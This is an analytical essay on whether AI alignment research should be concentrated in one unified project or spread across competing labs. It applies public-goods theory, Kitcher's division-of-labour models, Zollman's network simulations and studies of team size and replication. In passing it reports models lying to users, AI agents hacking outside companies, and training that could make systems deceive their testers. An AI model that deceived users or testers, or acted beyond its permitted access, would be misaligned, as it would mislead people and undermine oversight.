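If all five must succeed, because any project that fails will build a catastrophic system anyway, the chance that they all do is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. A single project has a 40 per cent chance in both cases, as do five projects that use the same method and succeed or fail together. Scher and Davidson in effect disagree about which case AI development resembles.

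Reality probably lies between the extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) analyses intermediate cases, called weaker-link and better-shot. For example, a lab with a good method could rescue some of the other labs but not all. The next table compares the two examples, still assuming that each independent project has a 40 per cent chance of solving alignment and a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

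| Projects | At least one solves alignment | At least one causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 10% |
| 4 | 87% | 19% |
| 6 | 95% | 26% |

The second project adds 24 percentage points to the chance of a solution and about 5 to the chance of a disaster. The sixth adds only 3 points to the chance of a solution and about 4 to the chance of a disaster. The inputs are invented, and how to weigh the two chances against each other depends on whether the solution would arrive in time. But the benefit of extra attempts shrinks quickly, while each small, independent risk adds nearly its full amount to the total. This may be why Davidson, later in the same discussion, thought two projects were probably better than one and also better than six.

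Hirshleifer showed that people tend to contribute too little to best-shot public goods, because each can wait for someone else to succeed. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in the laboratory that free riding was greatest in best-shot problems and least in weakest-link ones. If five labs each expected another to solve alignment, each lab's chance of success might fall from 40 per cent to, say, 10 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeded would then be 41 per cent, hardly better than the 40 per cent chance of a single project that tried properly.

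A solution also has to reach the labs that lack it. Scher doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors, and thought they had so far shared little safety research that was directly useful in products. Davidson replied that a lab need not give its method away. It could use its aligned AI to test other companies' systems, or prove to customers that its own product was safer. Scher guessed that fewer than 500 people, and possibly none, could check such a proof. Davidson thought others would defer to a regulator or another expert body, as they do with many safety claims.

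They also disagreed about whether customers would care. During the discussion, several companies released models that blatantly lied to users, and many people, including Scher, switched to them because they were more capable. Scher took this as moderate evidence against relying on consumer pressure. Davidson agreed and said other conversations had made him more worried about racing, but he doubted that a typical government-led project would do much better.

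### Is attack easier than defence?

Extra attempts at AGI are valuable if aligned systems can contain a misaligned one, because a good project can then make up for a bad one. Otherwise, one bad project is enough to cause a disaster. Scher believes that with similar resources on both sides, those trying to destroy humanity would beat those trying to protect it. He argues that people are easy to kill and can be extorted through threats to their families. Terrorists often succeed, and assassins have killed 8 per cent of US presidents in office. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also seem to him to favour the attacker.

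Scher's examples support the more modest claim that killing some people is easier than protecting everyone, since assassins and terrorists have succeeded with far fewer resources than the states that oppose them. But the United States survived every assassination, and Scher himself thinks that killing all of humanity with current technology would be hard. He answers that seizing power may require much less, and that extortion might be enough.

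The balance probably differs between kinds of attack. Some people expect aligned systems to copy any strategy that gives a misaligned one an advantage, which is plausible if the strategy is to earn money or acquire computer chips. Copying helps less if the strategy is to release a virus, because releasing another one protects nobody. Scher thinks some defences would work, but most of those he lists, such as controlling who may use advanced computing infrastructure, resemble the centralisation he argues for.

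Hadshar drew the opposite conclusion from the same fear. She was more worried about a misaligned system with no powerful rival than about one or even several alongside powerful aligned systems. A unified project has fewer chances to produce a misaligned system, but any it did produce would meet less opposition. Her point matters a great deal if defenders with more computing power can hold out, but little if attack is so much easier than defense that the aligned systems could not stop it.

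If one misaligned system anywhere is enough to cause a disaster, as Scher assumes, then merging the American labs would still leave the risk from every Chinese developer. One participant in the Forethought discussion thought the case for joining the US and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the case for centralising within the United States, because American regulators can restrain American companies but have no such power over China. Hadshar thought it very unlikely that the two countries would agree.

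Davidson expects the answer to change over time. For present systems and those of the next few years, he thought that one good project would save the rest "by a large margin", but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies. This fits his view of present systems, since one developer's failure harmed outsiders without causing a catastrophe, but it is not evidence about later ones. If he is right about both, governments would want several developers now and far fewer later, and would have to make the change before anyone had seen the weapons that justified it.

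## How effort should be divided among rival approaches

The examples in the previous section gave each project a fixed chance of solving alignment. In practice, an approach's chance depends on how many people work on it, and a researcher who joins one approach is unavailable to the others. Philosophers of science call the problem of how to divide researchers among approaches the division of cognitive labour.

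In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. They all agree that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use them. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have revealed it.

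Kitcher thinks real sciences have sometimes avoided this trap because some scientists were stubborn. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift even though geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents. Kitcher argues that geology was better off with du Toit even if du Toit was unreasonable.

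In Kitcher's model, each method's chance of success depends on how many researchers work on it. The chance starts at zero, rises as researchers join, and levels off at the value it would have with unlimited researchers. In the simplest version, each new researcher adds less than the one before. Once the better method has many researchers, an extra one can therefore raise the overall chance of success more by joining the worse method.

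### A hundred researchers and two methods

Suppose 100 researchers can work on either of two safety methods. With n people on method A and m on method B, the chances of success are

A: 0.6(1 − e^(−n/30))

B: 0.4(1 − e^(−m/20))

Method A has the higher maximum chance of success, 60 per cent against 40. It is also slightly better for someone working alone (1.97 per cent against 1.95), so everyone can agree that A is the better method. The results below assume that the two methods succeed or fail independently.

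| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 58% | 0% | 58% |
| 90 | 10 | 57% | 16% | 64% |
| 80 | 20 | 56% | 25% | 67% |
| 65 | 35 | 53% | 33% | 69% |
| 50 | 50 | 49% | 37% | 68% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The best split is 64 people on A and 36 on B, which is about 11 percentage points better than putting everyone on A. The hundredth person on A adds only 0.07 of a point, while the same person would add 0.8 of a point on B, even allowing for the cases in which A succeeds anyway. Any split with 50 to 80 people on A comes within two points of the best result. Most of the loss comes from leaving B with nobody or almost nobody.

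A small field has less reason to divide its researchers among methods. With ten researchers and the same curves, the best split beats putting everyone on A by less than half a point. Kitcher finds that dividing the work helps when the workforce is large, methods respond quickly to extra effort, or neither method is much more promising than the other.

The gain also depends on the methods failing for different reasons. If B could succeed only when A did, the 65 to 35 split would give 53 per cent, less than the 58 per cent from ignoring B. Two safety methods that rest on the same untested assumption about how AI systems learn might be close to this case.

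Kitcher assumes that the chemists will recognise a correct answer when they see one. He relaxes this somewhat in a second model, where a community has to choose between two theories and only one is true. If everyone works on the favourite, the community gains u₁ when it is true and loses u₁ when it is false. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, when the true theory overcomes its problems, and otherwise gains nothing. Let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it, and let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that the favourite and its rival are true. Dividing is then better if

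pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

With odds of 55 to 45 and u₂ worth half of u₁, p only has to exceed 20 per cent. Dividing looks worse if acting at once is very valuable, because that makes u₁ large compared with u₂. The model also assumes that a false theory never overcomes all its problems, which Kitcher calls "very optimistic". That assumption would be dangerous in AI safety, where a flawed method might pass every test on systems too weak to expose the flaw.

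### Credit as a way of spreading people out

Researchers who care only about using the best method will all choose A. Kitcher suggests that vainer researchers would do better as a group. Suppose they all want a prize for the discovery, and that everyone working on a successful method is equally likely to win it. Each researcher's chance of winning then falls as more people join the same method, so crowded methods become less attractive.

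In the example, people keep leaving A until the split is 60 to 40, when everyone has the same 0.86 per cent chance of the prize. Although nobody planned this split, it gives a 68.5 per cent chance that at least one method works, which is almost the best possible. The 0.86 per cent figure ignores the cases in which both methods succeed. If a coin toss decides who was first in those cases, the split settles at 65 to 35.

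The philosopher Michael Strevens applied this idea to the priority rule, the custom by which the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and those close behind get little or nothing. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) argues that the rule directs effort efficiently when any success after the first adds little benefit to society. This is roughly Hirshleifer's best-shot problem, so the argument fits AI safety less well if labs keep their solutions to themselves, or if a second, independent solution would be a valuable check on the first.

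Competition for credit does not always spread researchers across different approaches. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself examined ways the priority rule might fall short. The race to publish first also leads to lower-quality research, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University.

Kitcher found another failure when methods achieve little until they have a critical mass of workers. Suppose A and B keep their ceilings of 60 and 40 per cent, but each needs 30 people to reach its ceiling. With all 100 people on A, each person has a 0.6 per cent chance of the prize. On Kitcher's S-shaped curve, one person who switched to B would have only a 0.13 per cent chance, so nobody switches. The community's chance of success stays at 60 per cent, although it would be 76 per cent with at least 30 people on each method.

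Ten people who moved to approach B together would each have about a 1 per cent chance of the prize. Kitcher therefore sees some use in autocratic laboratory heads, who can move a whole group at once. This supports having organisations, but it does not settle how many there should be, because either the head of a rival company or a division head inside a unified project could move a group to B.

It is also unclear whether the rewards AI companies compete for encourage them to try different approaches to safety. Competition pushes firms towards the same method in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, but it pushes researchers towards different methods in Kitcher's, because each person who joins a method lowers the others' chance of winning the prize with it. A company that finds a neglected way to make AI more capable can expect a huge reward. The reward for a neglected way to make AI safe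 depends on whether customers, regulators or other researchers value it. So companies might explore many ways to make AI more capable and still mostly choose the same approach to safety, the cheapest acceptable one.

### A planner in place of a prize

Kitcher introduces the problem by asking the reader to imagine being a "philosopher-monarch" who can judge the merits of every theory and tell every scientist what to work on. Science has no such monarch, but in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) argues that institutions and research policy already affect how scientists divide their work. Because switching methods is hard for scientists, he thinks planners should concentrate on training and recruitment. A unified AGI project would have much more control than a typical research funder, since it could decide whom to hire and what they worked on.

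In principle the planner could impose the best split directly, without waiting for ambitious people to notice that B had too few researchers. It could also move 30 people at once if B needed a critical mass.

The planner would not need to know the curves precisely. Suppose it thought B's ceiling in the original example was 20 per cent when it was really 40. It would assign 76 people to A and 24 to B, and the true chance of success would be 67.7 per cent, less than a percentage point below the best achievable. It would assign nobody to B only if it put B's ceiling below about 3.5 per cent.

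So in this example, a planner that misjudges B does little harm, but one that refuses to fund it loses 11 points. Such a refusal could be political. A director who had built a career on A might dismiss B, or a government that had promised quick results might want everyone on the favourite. A planner could also compromise by giving B a token team. With the S-shaped curve, five people on B would have only a 3 per cent chance of success, and their likely failure could look like evidence against B.

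### Searching without a map

The researchers in Kitcher's model already know which methods exist and roughly how promising they are. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulated scientists who have to discover this for themselves. It represented a research topic as a grid of 10,201 possible approaches, with similar approaches next to each other. The height of each square represented the importance of what a scientist would learn by using that approach. Most of the grid was flat and had no importance, but it contained two hills.

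Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. Controls ignored everyone else and climbed whenever they found a slope. Followers preferred squares others had already visited, and mavericks preferred unvisited ones. Ten mavericks nearly always found both peaks, in 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95 of 100 runs, but took 6,075 rounds on average. Even 200 followers found both peaks in only 12 per cent of runs.

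In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised the share of the hills that the community explored from 7 to 15 per cent. They concluded that mavericks prompted followers to explore more. Because they assumed that being a maverick was more costly, they recommended a community of mostly followers with a few mavericks.

Much of this result came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the code and found that controls on flat ground stood still 98 per cent of the time. Followers often got stuck moving back and forth between two squares, because the program checked whether a neighbouring square was at least as good as the current one instead of strictly better.

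With the errors corrected, ten controls found both peaks in every run, in 107 rounds on average. Ten mavericks did so in only 75 per cent of runs, and took 121 rounds when they succeeded. The mavericks did not help the followers. A hundred followers explored 23 per cent of the hills by themselves and 21 per cent after 50 mavericks joined them. The community's gains therefore came entirely from the mavericks' own discoveries.

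Alexander and colleagues also point out that people can work on different projects even if they all choose projects the same way. They simulated a "swarm" in which everyone followed the same rule, which included turning away from any neighbour who came too close. A hundred swarm scientists typically found both peaks in 37 rounds, compared with 54 for mavericks, though the swarm scientists also had occasional flashes of insight about which way the peak lay. A unified project with a single culture could similarly cover many approaches if that culture discouraged people from duplicating their colleagues' work.

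The value of learning from others depends on the landscape too. Alexander and colleagues ran further simulations in which a scientist held up to 96 beliefs, and the value of each could depend on several others. Copying other people's improvements greatly sped up progress where similar sets of beliefs had similar value. Where changing one belief could alter the value unpredictably, copying made almost no difference to the final result and sometimes did harm, because a change that helped one scientist did not fit another's other beliefs. Nobody knows which kind of landscape alignment research has. If it is the second kind, a safety technique that works in one lab's training process may fail in another's.

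Variety among scientists may still be useful despite these corrections. *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma, 2015) attributes Weisberg and Muldoon's results to implausible modelling choices and presents an alternative model in which mixing explorers and followers helps under some conditions. Any benefit depends on details that nobody has measured for AI safety.

### Does diversity trump ability?

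Lu Hong and Scott Page made a better-known argument for variety with a 2004 theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". Alexander and colleagues describe the model's problem-solvers as differing in both their search strategies and how they represent the problem. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, but that wherever one gets stuck short of it, some other solver can make an improvement. Given this and some further conditions, a group chosen at random from a large enough pool will outperform a group of the best individuals.

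The proof depends on the pool containing many copies of each kind of solver. If the pool is large enough, the best individuals are all copies of the same top performer, so they get stuck in the same places. A large random group almost certainly includes every kind of solver, so some member can always improve on the current solution until the group reaches the best one.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has little content beyond its assumptions. It compares identical solvers who sometimes fail with a group that, by assumption, cannot get stuck. Real experts are not identical, so the theorem gives little reason to think that a random group of researchers would beat a carefully chosen one. Her objection does not affect the more modest point that adding another excellent researcher has little value if that person will get stuck exactly where the others do.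 A project could act on that by hiring people with different methods, without lowering its standards.

### From methods to organisations

In the example of 100 researchers, who employs them does not affect the chance of success. A unified project with 65 people on A and 35 on B has a 69 per cent chance, and so do two companies that together divide their researchers that way. If both companies put everyone on A, the chance falls to 58 per cent. Competition could waste effort where a method needs a critical mass of researchers, since three secretive teams of ten would make less progress than one team of 30.

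The argument for several organisations therefore also depends on the premise that a single management would spread people less widely than several would. One reason to believe this is that a single director's prejudice affects everyone. Suppose any director has a 50 per cent chance of dismissing B. A unified project then has a 50 per cent chance of assigning nobody to B, but if four directors judge independently, the chance that they all dismiss it is only about 6 per cent. If they all defer to the same early results, as researchers in Kevin Zollman's network models can do, four directors offer no more protection than one.

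A single planner might instead spread effort across more approaches than competing companies would. Each of the four companies might prefer A and hope that somebody else will try B, whereas a planner responsible for the whole field knows that nobody else will. The economics of parallel development gives such a planner a reason to fund several approaches at once. But it would have to keep funding B even when its own experts agreed that A was better, and when moving B's researchers to A would make A look stronger.

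## How a research community can agree too early

When researchers can only judge a method by trying it, they learn nothing more about it once they stop using it. A community that drops a method after a few poor results may never discover that those results were bad luck.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this danger in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The model is based on what statisticians call a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different rates and can learn the rates only by playing, but every turn on the worse machine costs money.

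### Two unlucky trials

In Zollman's version, medical researchers have an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher starts with some confidence that the new treatment is better. In every round, each uses whichever treatment now looks better to them, sees their own results and those of any colleagues they are in contact with, and updates their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Using the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one.

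Suppose the new treatment is better. Zollman imagines four researchers. Only two of them, C and D, think the treatment is worth trying, and both get a disappointing result. Everyone agrees that such a result has a 40 per cent chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse. Each disappointing result therefore multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D's odds start at 66 to 34 and fall to about 46 to 54 after both results.

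| Researcher | Confidence in the new treatment at first | Treatment used | Confidence after seeing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | Old | 18% |
| B | 49% | Old | 30% |
| C | 51% | New | 32% |
| D | 66% | New | 46% |

Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody ever tries it again. The chance of two disappointing results in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If D had not heard about C's result, she would still have been 56 per cent confident that the new treatment was better and would have run another trial.

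The danger grows if the trials continue. D gives up once bad results outnumber good ones by two, and the chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)², or 44 per cent. When all four share everything, they see the same evidence and the last one stops when D does, so the group is as likely to give up as D would be alone. If C and D never compared results, C would eventually give up in 67 per cent of cases and D in 44 per cent, but both would in only 30 per cent. Whichever one carried on could later show the others a long record of success.

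In the model, a community cannot make the opposite mistake of permanently adopting a new treatment that is worse, because the people using it keep collecting evidence against it and eventually stop. This correction depends on failures being visible, and the failures of a flawed AI safety method might not be.

### Sparse networks and stubborn researchers

Zollman simulated groups of researchers arranged in three ways. In a ring, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a ring with one member whose results everybody sees, and in a complete network everybody sees all the results. Over 10,000 runs of each, the ring settled on the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The ring was also the slowest to settle and the complete network the fastest, with the wheel in between.

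He then tested every possible network of three to six people. The proportion of possible links that existed predicted reliability better than any other common measure of a network's shape. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two. The five fastest had all or nearly all of the possible links. Some small gains in reliability took much more time.

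Sparse networks did better because unlucky results influenced fewer people. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, a complete network of six was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to stop testing it by the next round.

In a later paper, Zollman (2009) made both treatments uncertain and varied how stubborn the researchers were. He treated their initial beliefs as equivalent to results from earlier trials. When these beliefs counted for very little beside the 1,000 trials each researcher ran per round, the ring again did best. The complete network did best when he made them worth thousands of trials. In the complete network, stubborn researchers kept testing the treatment they favoured despite poor early results, and because they shared all their results, they eventually saw enough evidence to change their minds. Researchers who were both stubborn and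 poorly connected often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test rival ideas and then gives way to agreement. Permanent disagreement would also be a failure.

### The stomach ulcer case

Zollman's historical example is peptic ulcer disease. Two bacteriologists proposed in 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers, and others began to blame stomach acid at almost the same time. Both ideas had supporters until 1954, when Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then abandoned the bacterial theory. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities fined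 him.

In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall could not convince other scientists, so he drank a solution of them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman thinks medicine might have recovered sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study, or if more of its readers had been too stubborn to believe it.

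The case fits the model imperfectly, because C and D were unlucky, whereas Palmer used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. A thousand more biopsies with the same stain would probably have misled him again. Keeping more researchers interested in bacteria would have helped only if some of them had also used a different stain, as Warren did.

### When keeping researchers apart helps

Zollman's result holds in a much narrower range of cases than he claimed. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated his simulations with many more combinations of settings. Zollman had given the two treatments nearly equal success rates, 50 and 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment's success rate was 51 per cent, and vanished at 52.5 per cent.

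Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring found it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds. The ring's advantage in accuracy was greatest when groups were small, each round produced little data and the treatments were hard to tell apart. The ring was never less accurate than the complete network, but in easy cases it was slower and added little or no accuracy.

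Rosenstock and colleagues point out that this leads to odd advice, because researchers would have to share less data exactly when they had too little of it. In their 2016 preprint, they called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation", though the published version is milder. They prefer to have some researchers keep exploring, or to require more evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory.

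The second remedy works well in the example of the four researchers. Suppose C and D each had to run ten trials, sharing every result, before anyone made a final decision. D would reject the better treatment only if nine or fewer of the 20 results were good, which happens 13 per cent of the time. The figure is 44 per cent when they can stop at any point, and 30 per cent when they never talk. Even A, who began as a sceptic, would wrongly reject it only 24 per cent of the time. The drawback is that they would also have to finish all 20 trials if the treatment were worse.

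Alignment research may be one of the hard cases, since few organisations can experiment on the most capable systems. There is much less reason to restrict sharing on problems that researchers can measure easily and repeatedly, such as whether a filter blocks a known kind of harmful request. Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can say which real communities resemble which models.

### Who will try the unpopular option?

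The researchers in these simulations never test a treatment that they think is worse. Real researchers might test one to learn from it, but they can also free-ride, as in Hirshleifer's best-shot problems, by leaving the test to somebody else.

In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) model researchers who usually choose whichever of two options has done better so far but sometimes try the other. They argue that scientists left to themselves would explore less than is good for science, and that encouraging unpopular, risky work would sometimes improve the results.

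Exploration also changes which network is best. In the cases Rosenstock and colleagues re-examined, groups of eight did better in a ring than in a complete network when members tried the apparently worse option 5 per cent of the time, but did better in a complete network at 35 per cent. If members are already trying both options, sharing the results does little to reduce variety. Again, the differences between networks faded when one option was clearly better.

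Some evidence suggests that people leave exploration to others. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) gave volunteers a shared bandit problem and found behaviour consistent with free-riding, although some became "lonely pioneers" who experimented on their own. Organisations may explore more. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how a group of large scientific labs allocated their resources, estimates that the labs explored extensively and that their output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not. Citations, however, are a poor guide to whether a lab found the right answer. A lab that controls its own budget keeps much of what it learns, so it has a reason to explore that an individual lacks, and the same would be true of a unified AGI project.

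Philosophers of science have suggested several ways for funders to promote transient diversity. A funder can spend most of its money on the favourite theory and reserve some for less promising ones. It can give long grants to labs that would otherwise have to switch to popular topics, and compensate researchers for the credit they are likely to miss. Where experts disagree about which proposals are best, it can draw lots among the good ones. Confirmation bias and distrust between groups also prolong disagreement in simulations, but encouraging them would be unwise because, when strong, they divide a community into camps that never agree.

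A unified project could do all of this as its own funder, while separate companies might need a government or a charity to do it for them.

### Experiments with people

In problems like those in Alexander and colleagues' further simulations, the value of one part of a solution depends on the others, so somebody who accepts only improvements can get stuck on a mediocre answer. Lazer and Friedman simulated groups working on such problems in 2007. Each member either made small improvements or copied a more successful neighbour. The more efficiently the network spread information, the worse the group did in the long run, because everybody copied the first decent solution and stopped looking elsewhere.

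Experiments with people have given conflicting results. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem. Exploring put individuals at a disadvantage but helped the group, as the theory predicted. However, efficient networks outperformed inefficient ones, and Mason and Watts found no evidence for the supposed advantage of slow communication.

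Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found that groups ended up with better solutions when their members saw fewer of one another's. The 180 participants, all with training in statistics, had to choose which variables to include in a predictive model. In each of eight trials, members of one group could see the best solutions from the whole group, while members of the other could see only those of four neighbours. After the first round, the average solution in the well-connected groups was 69 per cent better than in the sparse groups. By the end, the sparse groups had better solutions in all eight trials. They found the best possible solution in four trials, while the well-connected groups never found it.

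The well-connected and sparse groups explored equally often. But in the well-connected groups, 64 per cent of people copied the best available solution in the first round, so they then all searched in the same area. The sparse groups tried 36 per cent more solutions.

Brackbill and Centola designed their experiment to match Lazer and Friedman's assumptions. Participants could change their own model only by adding or removing a variable, and the software undid any change that made the model worse. The results show that real people can agree too early under those rules, but people do not always agree too early, as Mason and Watts's results show.

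How people copy their contacts may explain some of the disagreement. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which sparse networks performed better when members copied their most successful contact, while efficient networks performed better when members copied the most common solution among their contacts.

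Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, propose another explanation. Their simulated problem-solvers have different skills, and each can either copy a colleague's solution or collaborate by asking what the colleague would try next in its place. Groups of 16 that only copied did better in a line, where each member had at most two contacts, than in a complete network, where every member was connected to all the others. Groups that only collaborated did better in the complete network. On hard problems, groups that only copied found worse solutions than the same individuals working alone. Groups that only collaborated found the best solutions, but many members never adopted them. Collaborating first and copying later gave the benefits of both.

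The model reproduces both conflicting findings, but it does not establish that Mason and Watts's participants succeeded because they were collaborating in this sense. It does suggest that an organisation's teams could criticise each other's work and offer ideas from the start, but wait to adopt a common method.

### A single project that keeps its teams apart

A unified project would resemble a complete network by default. Its staff would probably share meetings, tools and records, so a disappointing result in one team could quickly discourage the others. Rival companies keep more of their results secret, which makes them a sparser network, at least for unpublished work. This secrecy can keep research varied without everyone benefiting from the variety. In one simulation, a small group that read everybody's results but hid its own found the truth more often than the rest, because the others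 had less evidence and kept trying both options for longer, and the small group learned from their trials.

A project could also deliberately withhold results between its teams and release them later. Companies have less reason to do this. The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration did something similar when it produced the first image of a black hole. Four teams used different methods to turn the same data into images, and did not compare them until all four had finished. The aim was to catch errors more than to keep rival theories alive, but the example shows that one scientific project can keep its teams apart for a time.

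Such separation would achieve little if the director saw every result and could close a team at any moment. In the example of the four researchers, a director who shared D's initial confidence and saw every result would abandon the better treatment 44 per cent of the time, even if C and D never spoke. The director would have to commit to funding each approach until a fixed date, or until its team had gathered a fixed amount of evidence, even if the early results were bad.

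Some results should be shared without delay. If one team found that a training method made its systems deceive their testers, another team using that method would need to know immediately. The project could share such warnings at once and hold back only comparisons showing which approach was ahead, though a serious enough warning would also reveal which approach was behind.

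## What studies of real science show about size, centralisation and dominance

Kitcher's and Zollman's models predict harm when a few people or one idea dominate a field. Researchers have looked for this harm in the papers, citations and grant records of real scientists. Most of the evidence is correlational and comes from biology and medicine, and one of the best-known results is now disputed.

### Centralisation and replication

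In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) examined 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They compared these claims with the results of a programme in which robots tested thousands of drugs on cells. They counted a claim as replicated if the robots' results showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

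They then looked at who had made 2,493 of the claims, all of which had support from several papers and consistent results from the robots. They called a community centralised if a few authors had worked on many of the papers about a claim while most had worked on only one. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times the odds in the least centralised. So if a claim from the least centralised community had a 75 per cent chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have a 52 per cent chance.

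A claim supported by many papers, all from a centralised community, was about as likely to replicate as a claim supported by one paper. Two papers that shared an author agreed about a drug's effect 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for papers by separate teams. Some of that extra agreement was probably due to shared errors.

The communities that shared authors also tended to share methods and to cite the same earlier work. When Danchev and colleagues put all these factors into one model, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the other factors' effect. So it is unclear whether a centralised community would do better if its teams used different methods, as a unified AGI project with rival internal teams would attempt to do.

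Centralisation may not have caused the failures, either. Other scientists may have stayed away from some claims because they already looked doubtful, leaving one group to publish about them. Danchev and colleagues also accept that large undertakings such as the Human Genome Project need some centralisation, and that people who have worked together before are more productive. But they could detect the errors only because the robots' results came from outside the communities that had published the claims. A unified project that did all its own testing would lack such an outside check.

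### Large teams and large grants

Size might also affect how original research is. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, studied this with the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had devised to measure whether a piece of work displaces what came before it. For a scientific paper, the index is

D = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

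where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A paper that makes everyone forget its predecessors scores 1. One that later authors always cite alongside its predecessors scores −1, and Wu and colleagues say that it develops existing ideas.

Wu and colleagues first applied the disruption index to more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, and the version published in *Nature*, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), covers more than 65 million. In the earlier version, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software as teams grew from one person to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the most-cited 5 per cent, but 72 per cent more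 likely to write one among the most disruptive 5 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists' work in teams of different sizes and adjusted for subject matter.

The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, including AI, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The database did not include conference papers. Small teams funded by major government agencies were also no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that grant reviewers may have been cautious, or that the teams may have committed to a plan to get the grant. If so, dividing a state-run AGI project into small teams would not by itself make its research more original.

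Evans concluded that funders should act "like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and support many small, largely separate efforts, according to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*. Owen-Smith told The Scientist that science needs both large and small teams.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie argue that the finding is largely an artefact of the length of papers' reference lists. Larger teams cite more references, and the more references a paper has, the more likely it is that anyone citing the paper will also cite one of them. This lowers the paper's disruption score even if it is just as original. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of solo authors, disruption rose with team size.

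They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. On this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index ranks a randomly chosen Nobel Prize-winning paper above an ordinary one 98 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the old index.

Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). They discuss a Nobel-winning paper that reported an exotic state of matter in sodium atoms shortly after another team had created it in rubidium. The paper scores −0.55 on the old index, which fits work that extended someone else's discovery, but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old index classifies as developing earlier ideas, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

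The reason is mathematical. Suppose N later papers cite a paper, a of them also cite a particular reference, and b others cite only that reference. The new index scores the pair as

(N − 2a)/(N + b)

The score is negative only if a is more than half of N, which is impossible when the reference has fewer than N/2 citations. Most references are cited much less than a Nobel-winning paper, so they raise its average. This probably also explains part of the new index's success at identifying prize-winning work, since heavily cited papers will tend to score well whether or not they displaced anything. Larger teams' papers get more citations on average, so they could score higher too.

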